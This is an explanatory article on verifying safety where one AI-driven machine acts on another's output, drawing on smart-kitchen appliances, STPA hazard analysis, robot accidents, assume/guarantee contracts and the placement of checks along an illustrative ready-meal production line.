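# Safety verification between cooperating AI-controlled machines that act on each other's outputs

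## How one machine's output becomes another machine's action

Safety verification between cooperating machines means showing that nobody gets hurt when one machine acts on another's output. Factories have long done some of this, as with presses that stop when a sensor detects a hand. The subject has grown because many of the machines that produce outputs now contain AI, meaning software that has learned from examples and whose mistakes are hard to list in advance. For example, a vision model measures a piece of food, and an oven uses the measurement to set its heating time. A language model writes code that moves a robot arm. In a warehouse, software marks where a parcel appears in a camera image, and a gripper closes on that spot.

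The *producer* is the machine or AI system whose output passes to another machine. The *receiver* is the machine that acts on that output, and the *handoff* is the point where the output passes between them. One machine can be both, as when an oven is the receiver of a cooking program and later the producer of a cooked meal.

### Four kinds of output

The simplest output is a reading or a label, such as a temperature, a thickness or the word "chicken". Samsung's Family Hub refrigerators use an internal camera to label the food on their shelves. A software update in 2026 added Google's Gemini model and raised the number of foods the refrigerator can identify from just over 100 to more than 2,000, according to Engadget's *Samsung's Bespoke update is big step towards a useful AI*. The software also reads handwriting on containers, as Asia Business Daily's *"AI Now Manages Ingredients"... Samsung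 Electronics Launches New 'Bespoke AI Family Hub'* reported. A handwritten label can mislead even when the software reads it correctly, for example when a tub marked "soup" now holds peanut sauce.

Samsung (2026) notes in the small print of its update announcement that users may need to check and adjust the food list, and that food the software cannot recognise may appear as an "unknown item". An "unknown item" entry is more useful to a receiving machine than a wrong name, because a designer can make the receiver reject it. The update also went to refrigerators that people already owned, so the machine producing the output can change overnight while the receiver stays the same.

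A plan or recipe is a list of steps with their settings, such as 180 °C for forty minutes. Some are very short, such as the blouse cycle described in Samsung's *A Home Companion Making Daily Life More Effortless* (2026). When someone selects this cycle on Samsung's washer-dryer, the same setting passes automatically to a separate clothes-care cabinet.

A program is a set of instructions that the receiver executes, usually with conditions and loops, such as code that a language model has written for a factory controller. It is harder to check than a recipe, which fills in a handful of values that a checker can compare with their limits. A program may behave well for a thousand runs and then do something else on the next, when a sensor returns an unexpected value.

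Finally, the output may be a physical item, such as a cooked meal, a machined part, or a sealed box. Its worst defect may not be visible, since a chicken portion that is raw in the middle can look much like a fully cooked one. Items also often travel with a record, such as a barcode or a temperature log. If the record doesn't match the item, a receiving machine that reads only the record will act on incorrect information.

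### Samsung's connected kitchen

Samsung sells a chain of this kind for the home. At the CES electronics show, Samsung (2026) presented a refrigerator feature called Video to Recipe, which converts recommended cooking videos into written steps. Hyoung Min Park, a Samsung vice president, told Tom's Guide in *'2026 could be a tipping point' for the smart kitchen* that the user can then store the recipe in an app or send it directly to an oven, an induction hob or another cooking appliance.

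A recipe can also reach an oven through Samsung's recipe app. In *Make every meal a joyful experience*, Samsung explains that a language-processing model converts any online recipe, whether from a blog or an Instagram post, into a standard format, and that a large language model can then adapt it. The recipe may therefore pass through two AI systems before the oven receives it.

The chain ends with an oven that acts on the recipe text. Announcing a set of recipes by the chef Jamie Oliver, Samsung (2025) said that its appliances can send a recipe from the refrigerator to the oven and set the temperature automatically. Oliver wrote those recipes with the appliances in mind, but when software converts a cooking video to text, the numbers are the software's version of what the cook said. The CES announcement does not specify whether an oven treats the two kinds of recipe differently, or how much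 of a converted video arrives as settings and how much as text on a screen.

A person still chooses the recipe and puts the food in. After that, on the account of Shaik (2026), in *Samsung's new AI refrigerator aims to solve the most stressful part*, all that remains is to press start. The support instructions for Samsung's connected ranges are more exact:

- Someone at the appliance closes the oven door and presses a button called Smart Control, which Samsung describes as a safety measure to confirm that the oven is ready.
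- On the phone, the user chooses the mode, temperature and time, presses START and answers YES to a prompt.
- Opening the door cancels the app's authority over the oven, and so does finishing or cancelling a cook. Someone then has to close the door and press Smart Control again.
- A gas oven never lights remotely. The app can change its temperature or turn it off, but a person has to turn it on at the control panel.

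Samsung's *NA36K6550T owners manual* also says that the user cannot start the oven remotely without specifying a cooking time, and that the oven keeps running if the Wi-Fi connection drops. The required cooking time makes a dropped connection more tolerable, since the oven still has an end time after losing contact with the phone. In LG's similar arrangement, the recipe's settings appear on the range's control screen and a person then presses START, which gives that person a chance to read the settings before the range starts heating.

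Hobs vary more. For the cooktops on Samsung's US support pages, the app can show which elements are on and, for electric and induction models, change the timer, but the instructions list no way to start a burner from the phone. *삼성전자, 김호윤 셰프와 '비스포크 AI 쿠킹쇼' 개최* (황, 2026) reports from a cooking demonstration in Korea that a recipe on the refrigerator can be sent to an induction hob, where one touch sets the heat and time to suit the cooking process. The cook still has to touch the hob, but does so to approve settings they would otherwise have entered by hand.

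Some of these conditions appeared in earlier product standards. *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2006), an amendment to a safety standard from the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC), covered remote operation. It required someone to set an oven's running time before a remote start and a person to switch the appliance to remote mode by hand, and it gave the controls on the appliance priority over remote commands. Later editions have replaced that text. The IEC's current standard for ovens and hobs, *Household and similar electrical appliances* (2024), added requirements for the remote operation of ovens and for the remote automatic regulation of induction hobs.

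Nearly all of these confirmations concern the state of the oven, such as whether somebody has been there recently, whether the door is shut, and whether the cooking will end. They do much less to verify the recipe. The steps that Samsung describes don't require anyone to compare the temperature in the text with the temperature in the video. Samsung may well run such a comparison in software without advertising it, and an experienced cook might spot a wrong temperature. But a person who presses START confirms only that the oven may heat, not that 200 °C is right for this dish.

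### What changes when the reader is a machine

A cook who reads a recipe also checks it, mostly without noticing, but a machine makes only the checks that someone built into it. Suppose an American recipe calls for cooking pork at 225 °F (about 107 °C) for six hours, but the conversion software drops the unit and a European oven runs the recipe at 225 °C. A simple upper limit will not catch the mistake, because 225 °C is an ordinary oven temperature. A cook would probably catch it, because hardly anyone roasts meat that hot for six hours. The oven will stop only if an engineer foresaw this sort of error and wrote a rule that checks temperature and time together.

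A person who reads a wrong number has a few seconds to reconsider before adjusting the dial. An automatic handoff can reduce that delay to almost nothing, and it will repeat the error on every item that follows until something stops it.

A user can delete a wrong entry from a food list and lose nothing, but no one can reverse burned meat or a blow from a robot arm. The same wrong label may be harmless on a refrigerator screen but dangerous when an oven acts on it. How much checking a handoff needs therefore depends at least as much on what the receiver will do with the output as on how accurate the producer is.

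Even so, a human reader is not always the safer choice. People do not pay attention to every item. A machine can apply a rule to every item at any hour, but someone has to think of the rule first.

### The vocabulary of checks

*Verification* is evidence that an output, or the running chain, meets its stated requirement. *Validation* is evidence that meeting that requirement keeps people safe. Suppose a kitchen requires the centre of every chicken portion to stay at a certain temperature for a certain time. Probe readings from the cooked portions are verification. Laboratory results showing that this temperature and time reduce dangerous bacteria to a safe level are validation. Without validation, the kitchen could meet its requirement every day and still make people ill because the requirement was too weak.

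A *gate* is a check that can withhold an output or an item until it passes. A rule that refuses any recipe without a cooking time is a small gate. A *monitor* watches while the machine acts, and can stop it or switch it to a fallback. The camera in some Samsung ovens is close to a monitor. Samsung says that the system monitors food to stop it overcooking, while Oliver describes an oven that can tell the cook if food is burning. If the camera only sends an alert, a person has to stop the cooking. Samsung also cautions that recognition may vary with the type of ingredient, how clean the oven is and how bright the room is.

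An *interlock* is a device or piece of logic that prevents an action until a required condition holds. On Samsung's ranges, for example, the app cannot control the oven until someone has closed the door and pressed the button. An interlock is different from a check on the output itself, because the door condition does not test whether a recipe is sensible.

When a check fails, the machine needs a *safe state* to enter, meaning the condition that does least harm. Engineers have to choose it case by case. Stopping is often safe for a robot arm near a person but hazardous for a cold store full of food. If an oven is halfway through a batch of chicken, turning off the heat prevents a fire but leaves the meat undercooked, so the safe state must also include holding the batch back.

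In a factory, much of this logic runs on a *programmable logic controller* (PLC), an industrial computer that reads sensors and drives equipment such as motors, valves and heaters. It typically reads its inputs, runs its program and sets its outputs many times a second. An AI system may recommend a setting, but the PLC is often what turns on the heater, so it is a natural place for limits that the AI system cannot override.

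### An illustrative ready-meal line

The worked numbers in the following sections come from one invented factory line, and every figure about it is illustrative. The line makes chilled chicken meals, one portion to a tray, at 1,200 trays an hour, or one every three seconds.

A vision model estimates the thickness of each raw portion from a camera image and picks a cook program, which the oven then runs. A cook program is a recipe in the sense used above, a stored set of temperatures and times, so the model doesn't write any code. A robot then packs the cooked portion into a tray and labels it, and a warehouse robot stores the tray and later dispatches it.

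| Producer | What passes on | Receiver | Hazard (illustrative line) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision model | Thickness estimate and chosen cook program | Oven | Undercooking |
| Oven | Cooked portion | Packing robot | An undercooked portion goes on unnoticed |
| Packing robot | Sealed, labelled tray | Warehouse robot | Wrong allergen label |
| Warehouse robot | Stored tray, ready to leave | Outgoing delivery | Broken cold chain |

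The *cold chain* is the unbroken refrigeration that the meal needs from packing to the customer. A fourth hazard, a moving machine striking a person, belongs to no single row because it can arise wherever the packing robot or the warehouse robot moves, even when every tray has no faults.

Undercooking shows why engineers need to check the handoffs as well as the machines. Suppose a portion is 30 mm thick, but the vision model estimates 20 mm. In a simple slab heated from both sides, the time heat takes to reach the centre grows roughly with the square of the thickness, so this portion needs about 2.25 times as long as a 20 mm one. The oven runs the shorter program without a fault. Its log shows the correct temperature and time for that program, so an engineer who inspected only the oven would find nothing to repair.

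The packing robot has no basis for rejecting the portion either, unless it can detect a raw centre. It applies a label, which may list the allergens correctly, and the tray moves on. If the cause is a misaligned camera, the same error can recur every three seconds, giving up to 200 trays the wrong cook program in ten minutes.

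## Mapping the chain and writing down what each handoff must guarantee

To find faults like the misread chicken portion, an engineer lists every handoff in the chain, then examines them one at a time. The list should include handoffs missing from the plan, such as an operator lifting a tray off the belt for a spot check or a technician copying settings from one oven to another.

At each handoff, the engineer asks whether the output could be missing, wrong, late, stale (once correct but now out of date), duplicated, in the wrong units, or meant for another item. The table answers these questions for the handoff between the vision model and the oven, assuming that each raw portion travels past the camera and through the oven on its own numbered cooking tray.

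| Fault | How it could arise (illustrative line) | What the oven does |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | The camera drops a frame | Repeats the previous program, unless a rule stops it |
| Wrong | A misaligned camera measures 30 mm as 20 mm | Runs too short a program |
| Late | The vision computer is overloaded | Starts a default program before the reading arrives |
| Stale | The camera software freezes on one image | Runs the same program for every portion |
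| Duplicated | The network delivers one reading twice | Applies the second copy to the next portion |
| Wrong units | An update changes millimetres to centimetres | Treats 3.0 cm as 3.0 mm |
| Another item | Someone lifts a tray off the belt after the camera | Runs each neighbour's program |

Many of these faults overcook some portions and undercook others. Overcooking mostly costs money, so the engineer traces the undercooked portion down the line to the customer who eats it. The factory's last chance to stop that portion is at dispatch, and it can do so only if a record links the sealed tray to the bad reading. If a robot arm could hit someone, the last chance to prevent it may come a fraction of a second after the wrong output. The engineer marks this point for every fault to see how much time a check has.

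### Finding unsafe commands with STPA

Questions about the output can miss a case in which the output is correct and the action is still dangerous. *System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (STPA), a method for finding hazards, looks at the action as well. Leveson and Thomas (2018), in *STPA Handbook*, set it out in four steps:

1. Name the losses to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. A hazard is a state of the whole system, such as "a tray leaves the site with undercooked chicken". A misaligned camera is a possible cause of that hazard.
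2. Draw the control structure, meaning which controller sends commands to what, and what feedback comes back. A producer that directs a receiver is a controller in this sense.
3. For each command, find the circumstances in which it would be unsafe.
4. Work out how each unsafe command could come about, and how a safe command could go astray after the controller sends it, since a command issued is not an operation completed.

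The third step recognises four ways for a command to be unsafe. Applied to heating on the illustrative line, they are:

- **No command:** the oven does not heat a raw portion.
- **A harmful command:** the oven runs a program too short for the portion's thickness.
- **Wrong time or order:** the oven starts only after the portion has stood in a warm room for hours.
- **Wrong duration:** the oven runs the right program but ends it four minutes early.

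Leveson and Thomas write each unsafe command in five parts: the controller, the type, the command, the context and the hazard. For example, "the vision model selects the short program when the portion is thick, so undercooked chicken leaves the site". The context must describe the true state of the portion. If the analyst writes "when the camera is misaligned" instead, the sentence names one cause, and the analyst may never look for the others.

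The handbook calls the four types provably complete. They may well be complete as categories, but somebody still has to think of the contexts, and the categories don't protect against one that nobody imagined.

In the fourth step, the analyst identifies the assumptions the controller was acting on when it sent the command. STPA calls these the controller's process model. The model can be wrong because feedback was false, delayed, out of order or absent, or because the controller misinterpreted correct feedback. In *Developing STPA Scenarios*, Thomas (2025) sorts these explanations into four classes, according to which parts of the control loop behave unsafely.

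Mars Polar Lander, a NASA spacecraft, shows why this step matters. According to Leveson and Thomas, sensors on its legs were meant to report touchdown so that the software could shut off the descent engines. Engineers expected the sensors to also give false signals when the legs unfolded, but nobody put this in the software requirements. Although no component had broken, the software registered a false signal as a landing and cut the engines about 40 metres above the surface.

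Leveson and Thomas also report that in every comparison with older methods, such as fault trees, STPA found every scenario the older methods found and many more, at much lower cost. This is a large claim from people who teach the method, and for some of the comparisons the handbook directs readers to presentations at MIT's own STPA workshops. The reasoning behind the claim is easier to accept, because a method that looks only for broken components would have found little on Mars Polar Lander.

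The handbook acknowledges that a control structure does not usually show how physically close things are. This weakness matters a good deal on a factory floor, where a person standing beside a robot will appear in the analysis only if somebody writes them into the context.

### The death at Goseong

On the evening of 7 November 2023, a robot killed a man in his forties at a produce centre in Goseong, South Korea. The robot lifted boxes of bell peppers off a conveyor and stacked them on pallets. The man worked for a company that installs robots and was checking the sensor when the arm seized him and pressed him against the belt. Forkliftaction's *South Korean robot kills worker, report* adds that sensor problems had delayed a test run by two days from its planned date of 6 November.

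Early reports said the robot mistook the worker for a box. The Korea Times' *S. Korean worker killed by industrial robot* (2023) attributed this to police, citing the Yonhap news agency, and The Asia Business Daily's *Robot Mistakes Person for Box... 40s Worker Dies in Crushing Accident* gave the same account.

Within two days a police official denied that the robot had mistaken the man for a box. In CBS News' *Industrial robot crushes worker to death* (2023), the official, who spoke anonymously, said security footage showed the man moving near the robot with a box in his hands, which had probably triggered the arm. "It's clearly not a case where a robot confused a human with a box," he said, because the machine was not sophisticated enough. Global News' *Robotic arm crushes man to death in South Korean vegetable packing factory* (2023) reported the same remark as meaning almost the opposite,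 that the robot could not tell the man from a box.

Daily Herald's *An industrial robot crushed a worker to death* reported that police were still looking into technical defects, although early evidence pointed more towards human error. The coverage from that week does not establish which explanation is correct.

In both accounts, the unsafe command is to start a pick while a person is within reach of the arm, but the two explanations lead to different repairs. If the detector misclassified the man as a box, a better detector might have saved him. If it correctly detected the box he was holding, even a perfect detector would have triggered the arm.

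The official's version is also easy to foresee, because someone testing a box detector is quite likely to hold a box in front of it. Calling that human error doesn't help much with the design, because the next technician may do the same. An interlock that keeps the arm still while anyone is within reach would protect against both versions of events. CBS News and the Daily Herald do not mention whether the robot had a fence or an interlocked gate.

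Similar deaths had happened before. WorkSafe's *Safety alert 06/2013* (2013) describes a machine operator at a fertiliser factory in Western Australia who accidentally activated a light sensor, causing the arm of a palletising robot to trap him against steel rollers. He had entered the fenced area with the power on, through a gap that let people in without setting off any safety device. In South Gyeongsang, the province that includes Goseong, a press robot had killed a worker in 2002 while he was checking a proximity sensor. The Korean case study *재해사례연구 기계분야* recommends locking off the main power before such inspections and fitting an interlock to the entrance. In both cases the sensor may have worked as designed.

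### Assumptions and guarantees

Before the arm at Goseong moved, there had to be a box at the pick point and nobody within reach. The detector could supply evidence only of the box. A *contract*, in the engineering sense, states what a machine assumes about its inputs and what it guarantees about its outputs, which makes such a gap visible.

*Assume/Guarantee Contracts for Dynamical Systems* (Sharf, Besselink and colleagues, 2020) defines a contract as a pair, C = (D, Ω). D is the set of inputs the machine may assume it will receive, and Ω is the set of acceptable input–output pairs. A machine satisfies the contract if (d, y) belongs to Ω for every input d in D and every output y it can produce from d. The contract requires nothing for inputs outside D. The inputs and outputs are whole histories rather than single values, so a guarantee can cover delays as well as amounts.

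Suppose machine 1 feeds machine 2, so that the output y₁ is also the input d₂. The combined contract has two parts:

- **Assumption:** the input d₁ belongs to D₁, and every y₁ that machine 1's contract allows for that input belongs to D₂.
- **Guarantee:** the final output y₂ is one that the two contracts allow in sequence. For some y₁, the pair (d₁, y₁) belongs to Ω₁ and (y₁, y₂) belongs to Ω₂.

Sharf and colleagues prove that if each machine satisfies its own contract, the pair satisfies the combined one. Machine 1 receives an input that its contract assumes, so its output meets its guarantee. The combined assumption places that output inside D₂, the set of inputs machine 2 assumes, so machine 2's guarantee applies as well. Most of the engineer's work is showing that everything machine 1's guarantee allows falls within what machine 2 assumes.

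On the illustrative line, engineers have validated the oven's program for portions up to 25 mm thick. The vision model's reading is wrong by at most 3 mm in either direction. If t is the true thickness and r is the reading, then:

- The vision model guarantees that t is no more than r + 3.
- The oven assumes that t is no more than 25.
- The handoff is therefore safe if r + 3 ≤ 25, which means r ≤ 22.

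The two contracts need a further rule, because the vision model may measure a 30 mm portion perfectly and still pass it to an oven that cannot cook it safely. A gate that lets through only portions with readings up to 22 mm prevents this.

The gate holds back some portions that the oven would have cooked properly, such as a 20 mm portion with a reading of 23 mm. Portions up to 19 mm always pass and portions over 25 mm never do, but anything between may pass or be held back. Reducing the maximum error to 1 mm would raise the gate's limit to 24 mm and waste less good food.

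"At most 3 mm" is the hardest part of this contract to establish. Engineers can measure a learned model's errors on thousands of portions, but the model could still make a larger error than any they measured. The guarantee also depends on assumptions, such as a clean lens and one portion lying flat on each tray.

Writing the oven's contract in full may reveal an assumption that no producer covers. Suppose engineers validated the program only for unfrozen chicken. The camera measures thickness, so it cannot guarantee that a portion is unfrozen, and one with a frozen centre could pass the gate and come out undercooked. Someone would have to add a temperature check or validate a longer program.

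Contracts also help when a machine changes. Sharf and colleagues say that one contract *refines* another if it assumes no more and guarantees at least as much wherever the other contract applies. If a new vision model has a 2 mm error under the same conditions as the old one, its contract refines the old contract, and the oven's part of the argument still holds. If the new model achieves 2 mm only under brighter lights, its contract does not refine the old one, because it assumes more.

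### What the message has to carry

A correct reading can still be applied to the wrong portion. Suppose the oven also has a short program, validated up to 15 mm, and the line is carrying both 10 mm and 21 mm portions. An operator lifts a tray off the belt between the camera and the oven, but its reading stays in the queue. Every later portion then gets the program meant for the one ahead of it. A 21 mm portion behind a 10 mm one gets the short program, although by the square rule it needs nearly twice as long.

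Every reading in that queue is accurate and passes the 22 mm gate. Over an hour the oven runs almost exactly the right number of short and long programs, so the mistake won't show in the totals. The message therefore has to include the tray's number. The oven reads the number on each tray as it enters and heats the portion only if that number matches the one in the message.

Units also belong in the message. NASA lost Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999 because ground software broke a written specification for units. The spacecraft occasionally fired its thrusters to shed momentum that had built up in its reaction wheels. As NASA's *The Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap* (2009) explains, "Small Forces" software on the spacecraft then sent data to companion software on Earth, which calculated the new position. The specification required the thruster data in newton-seconds, but the ground software's file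 gave them in pound-force seconds. The navigation software read the numbers as metric and underestimated the effect of the thrusters by a factor of 4.45, which led to the erroneous trajectory that NASA's *Mars Climate Orbiter Mishap Investigation Board Phase I Report* (1999) describes.

In JPL's *Mars Climate Orbiter Team Finds Likely Cause of Loss*, laboratory director Edward Stone regretted an "inability to recognize and correct this simple error". Writing a specification in a document doesn't stop a system from accepting a file that breaks it.

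On the ready-meal line, a message with a bare "3.0" would pass the 22 mm gate even if the number was in centimetres. A lower limit would catch this error, since no chicken portion is 3 mm thick. But a smaller conversion factor, such as 4.45, can turn one plausible number into another, so the message should state its unit and the oven should reject any unit it doesn't expect.

Factories already have communication protocols for messages on which safety depends, such as the signal that someone has crossed a light curtain. The network between the two machines may be an ordinary one that nobody has certified for safety, because the machines at each end check every message themselves. They use a few additions to the data:

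- A running number exposes lost, repeated or out-of-order messages.
- A time stamp, together with a time limit at the receiver, exposes delay. If nothing arrives in time, the receiver goes to its safe state.
- A checksum, a short code that the sender calculates from the contents, exposes corruption. Some protocols send the contents twice, each copy with its own checksum.
- Sender and receiver identifiers expose a message that has gone to the wrong machine.

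These measures deal with accidental errors. An ordinary checksum gives little protection against an attacker, who can change the message and recalculate the checksum to match. To detect tampering, the receiver needs a cryptographic code that only someone with a secret key can produce.

Leveson and Thomas bring security into STPA by also asking how an adversary could cause the feedback or command to go wrong. An attacker might forge a reading, block a genuine one, or flood the network so that the genuine reading arrives too late. They also give the example of cutting the power to a sensor, which cryptography can't prevent, so the receiver can only detect that readings are missing and stop.

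### When two machines depend on each other

The composition rule works for a chain that runs in one direction, but many machines depend on each other in both directions. On the illustrative line, the packing robot places sealed trays on a transfer table and the warehouse robot collects them. Suppose each robot's contract guarantees no collision over the table, provided the other robot keeps out while the first is there. If both reach in at once, they collide, but neither has broken its contract because the assumption in each contract was false.

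Engineers can avoid circular assumptions by ordering the machines so that each relies only on guarantees from machines earlier in the order. *Contract-Based Compositional Shielding for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Adalat, Hamel-De le Court and Belardinelli, 2026) shows that circular assumptions are still sound if a check certifies all the obligations together.

Their small example applies to the transfer table. Each robot can either keep out (0) or reach in (1), and the only unsafe combination is both reaching in (1, 1). If each robot may take only actions that are safe whatever the other does, both must always keep out, and no tray moves. If the warehouse robot has a binding obligation to keep out for now, the packing robot can safely reach in.

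The certification checks that all the obligations hold at the start and that no combination of permitted actions can ever break one. No obligation can then be the first to fail, so they can safely depend on one another in a circle. The argument covers only requirements that something bad never happens. Two robots that each wait for the other to go first can satisfy "never collide" forever without moving a tray. Adalat and colleagues tested their approach on learning agents in six environments. Their proofs use a finite model of each environment, and somebody would first have to build such a model for a real packing cell.

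*Conditional safety certificates* are meant for cases where engineers do not know in advance which machines will work together, or how well each will be working. Before a machine enters service, engineers list the guarantees it can offer, each with its conditions. Some conditions are guarantees it needs from other machines, and others are evidence it must gather about itself, such as a passed sensor test. When machines connect, or when their state changes, they exchange their current guarantees, and each selects the strongest guarantee whose conditions hold.

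An illustrative certificate for the oven could contain three entries:

- If the vision system guarantees an error of at most 3 mm, the oven accepts readings up to 22 mm.
- If the vision system guarantees only 5 mm, perhaps because the light is poor, the oven accepts readings up to 20 mm.
- If the vision system offers no guarantee, the oven accepts no portions.

This negotiation is very limited, and its outcome is predictable, because the machines choose among combinations that engineers have already approved. The negotiation depends on the vision system detecting when its own accuracy has fallen. If the light fades and the vision system still offers 3 mm, the oven will keep the looser limit.

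### False readings and incomplete models

The misaligned camera's message has the right tray number, the right unit, a fresh time stamp and a valid cryptographic code, but it gives the thickness of a 30 mm chicken portion as 20 mm, which is below the 22 mm limit. The message passes every check because the checks cover where the number came from and whether it arrived intact, not whether the measurement is correct.

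An accurate sensor can still mislead. Leveson and Thomas give the example of an aircraft sliding along a runway with locked wheels. The wheel sensors correctly report zero speed, so the braking software may conclude that the aircraft has stopped. At a water bottling plant described in eLCOSH's *Warehouse Worker Crushed by Forks of Laser Guided Vehicle* (2018), strips of torn pallet wrap often obstructed the sensors of driverless forklifts. A sensor that registers such a strip detects a real object, but perhaps not one that should affect the vehicle. To catch such errors, the factory needs evidence from a different source, such as a temperature probe in the cooked portion.

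Proofs have a related limit. In *Proof-Carrying Contracts*, Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) propose a form of run-time enforcement for software agents that make payments and bookings. The agent must attach to each action a mathematical proof that the action respects an agreed contract, and a separate program checks the proof before the action runs. The protection holds even if the agent is malicious. But each proof covers only the cases that the model of the agent's tools allows, and the people relying on it still have to trust that this model describes the world correctly. Ciliberto and colleagues also acknowledge that enforcement cannot repair a contract that demands the wrong thing.

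The 22 mm rule is a very short proof of this kind. The arithmetic is certain, but it assumes each portion has a single thickness. A portion that has folded over on its tray may be 20 mm thick where the camera measures it and 35 mm thick at the fold, so it could come out raw even though the calculation is correct. Engineers should therefore list the assumptions beside the proof and assign each one to someone who can notice when it stops being true. For folded portions, that may be whoever loads the trays.

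## Deciding where the checks go and keeping them independent

A map of the handoffs soon lists more possible faults than an engineer can check for. Each check also takes time and occasionally stops a good product. Knowing how fast small errors add up, and how many of them a check removes, helps engineers decide which checks are worth having.

### How errors add up

Suppose a job has ten steps, each step is right 95% of the time, and one wrong step spoils the result. If the steps fail independently, the whole job succeeds about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰).

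If ten steps fail together rather than independently, because one fault spoils all of them in the same 5% of jobs, the other 95% of jobs succeed. This helps little on a production line, because the bad jobs tend to come in a row, like trays passing under a misaligned camera.

Adding a check to a step changes its chance of coming out right. Dastidar (2026), in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?*, gives the new chance as:

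p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

- p is the chance that the step is right without a check, and p′ is the chance with one.
- c is the catch rate, the share of wrong outputs that the check flags.
- r is the fix rate, the share of those flagged errors that the correction repairs.
- f is the false-alarm rate, the share of correct outputs that the check flags.
- b is the breakage rate, the share of false alarms after which the "correction" spoils a good output.

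The first term of the formula is the share of steps that are right and stay right, and the second is the share that are wrong but that the check catches and the correction repairs. If p = 0.95 and the check has the illustrative values c = 0.8, r = 0.9, f = 0.02 and b = 0.1, then p′ = 0.95 × 0.998 + 0.05 × 0.72, or about 0.984, and ten such steps all succeed about 85% of the time.

A check can also increase errors. It helps only if it repairs more outputs than it breaks, which requires (1 − p)cr > pfb. With the same illustrative values, it stops helping once the step is right more than about 99.7% of the time. If the step were right 99.9% of the time, adding this check would more than double its errors, from 1 in 1,000 to about 2.3 in 1,000. Nearly every flag would be a false alarm, and one false alarm in ten would turn a correct output into a wrong one.

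A catch rate of 0.8 may be optimistic. Dastidar's company, Leni, sells an AI business analyst, and he tested one of the product's checks on 397 spreadsheet tasks. Separate software recalculated each finished spreadsheet, and a small model compared the results with the instructions. The check flagged 8 of the 40 wrong spreadsheets, and the system repaired 6 of those 8. It raised no false alarms on the 357 correct ones. With a catch rate of 0.2 and a fix rate of 0.75, ten steps that are each right 95% of the time would all succeed about 65% of the time. This is a vendor's study of its own product, but it is a good reason to measure a check's catch rate before relying on the check.

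The formula also assumes that somebody or something repairs the error and the job carries on. A gate on the ready-meal line more often holds the item back, so the useful figure is the share of released items that are wrong:

(1 − p)(1 − c) / [(1 − p)(1 − c) + p(1 − f)]

With the same illustrative values, about 1.1% of released items are wrong, compared with 5% before the gate. The gate holds back about 6% of all items, and roughly a third of those are good. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (Zhao, Guo and colleagues, 2026) derives the same ratio for a system that retries a step until the check accepts the result.

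### What happened to planted errors

Singh and Pawar (2026), in *The Hallucination Snowball*, tested how much a check's position matters. They built a chain of four language-model agents. The first agent extracted figures from company filings, the second calculated changes and ratios, the third wrote a report, and the fourth reviewed the report for consistency without seeing the filings. They altered 346 figures just after the first agent extracted them, usually by shifting a dollar amount by 15–40%. They ran the chain with no check, with one check at the end, and with the same check at each of the three handoffs.

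| Checks | Planted errors that survived | Reports free of planted errors |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60.7% | 18.6% |
| One at the end | 58.4% | 20.0% |
| One at every handoff | 16.2% | 68.6% |

The gate at the first handoff caught 75.4% of the errors, when they were still plain figures it could compare with the correct ones. After that handoff, the second agent might turn a wrong cost into "an 8.3% increase", and a checker would have to work backwards from the percentage to find the mistake.

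In the table, about as many errors survive with a final check as with no check at all, because the final check in this experiment could only report errors. It could not correct the text or withhold the report. In another part of the study, a similar number-matching program found 91.9% of the errors straight after the first agent and still found 67.1% in the final text. A final check that could withhold a report could therefore have stopped many of them.

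A factory's end gate has that power because it can keep a tray from leaving. The experiment is good evidence that errors get harder to find as each machine transforms them, but it doesn't show that a final gate on a physical line is a waste of money.

Singh and Pawar also call the third gate hard to justify where resources are tight, because it flagged only 10.7% of the errors. This judgment seems a little harsh, because only 24.6% of the planted values were still in the text after the first two gates.

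These gates had an unusual advantage because Singh and Pawar gave them the correct values. Nobody has a list of correct thicknesses for raw chicken portions, so a gate on the ready-meal line has to take its own measurements, which will have errors. The planted errors were also fairly large, and a 3% error would be harder to catch.

Together, the three gates added only about 0.9 seconds, and only one of their 266 interventions concerned a correct value. That ratio is the share of flags that were wrong. The false-alarm rate would instead divide the number of wrong flags by all the correct values the gates examined. In 87 of the 266 interventions, however, the next agent removed the wrong figure without replacing it with the right one. A gate in front of an oven therefore also needs a rule for what happens to the portion it has stopped.

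### Choosing the places

Engineers should put a gate before any step that nobody can undo. Where a machine can undo its work, checks can be further apart. Zhao and colleagues gave GPT-6 Astra, an OpenAI model, chains of sixteen arithmetic steps, and it made an error in 4.9% of steps. Without checks, it completed 51 of 100 chains correctly. Only one of another 100 chains failed when a program checked the work after every four steps and sent the model back to the last good point if it found a mistake.

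The choice of four steps came from a trade-off between checking often, which adds work, and checking rarely, which makes the model redo more work after each mistake. When errors are uncommon, the best number of steps between checks is roughly √(v/e), where v is the work one check takes, measured in steps, and e is the error rate per step. Zhao and colleagues set v to 0.874, which gives about four.

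Redoing a step after a failed check only works if the machine can undo that step. Software can convert a recipe repeatedly until the oven starts heating, but it can't reverse the cooking. Every check on the recipe, the thickness reading and the tray number therefore belongs before the heat comes on. Sealing and dispatch also need a gate before them, because sealing hides the food and the factory no longer has the tray after dispatch.

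Checking early also helps wherever an error costs little to correct. The table gives illustrative costs for three gates on the ready-meal line. Suppose that 12 of the 1,200 portions an hour get too short a program, and that each of the first two gates catches 90% of the undercooking errors that reach it.

| Gate (illustrative line) | Time per tray | False-alarm rate | False alarms an hour | Cost of each | Cost an hour |
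|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the oven: second thickness reading | 0.5 s | 2% | 24 | €0.10, to measure again | €2.40 |
| After the oven: temperature probe in the hot portion | 5 s | 1% | 12 | €2, for a cooked portion | €24 |
| Before dispatch: chilled temperature and probe record | 1 s | 0.5% | 6 | €4, for a sealed meal | €24 |

The gate before the oven has the highest false-alarm rate but the lowest cost, because a false alarm there only means measuring a raw portion twice. With the gate in place, the probe rejects about one undercooked portion an hour. It would otherwise reject about 11, at a cost of nearly €22. The gate therefore saves about €19 an hour and costs about €3.50, counting its false alarms and the extra work on the portions it catches.

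The probe is worth having even though its false alarms cost ten times as much, because without it about one undercooked portion an hour would get past the early gate and go to a customer. The early gate also can't catch a fault that arises later. If a heating element fails, every portion can come out raw in the middle even when every thickness reading is right. The line therefore needs a last gate that measures the food itself rather than the information about it. Food-safety plans often treat cooking as a critical control point for similar reasons.

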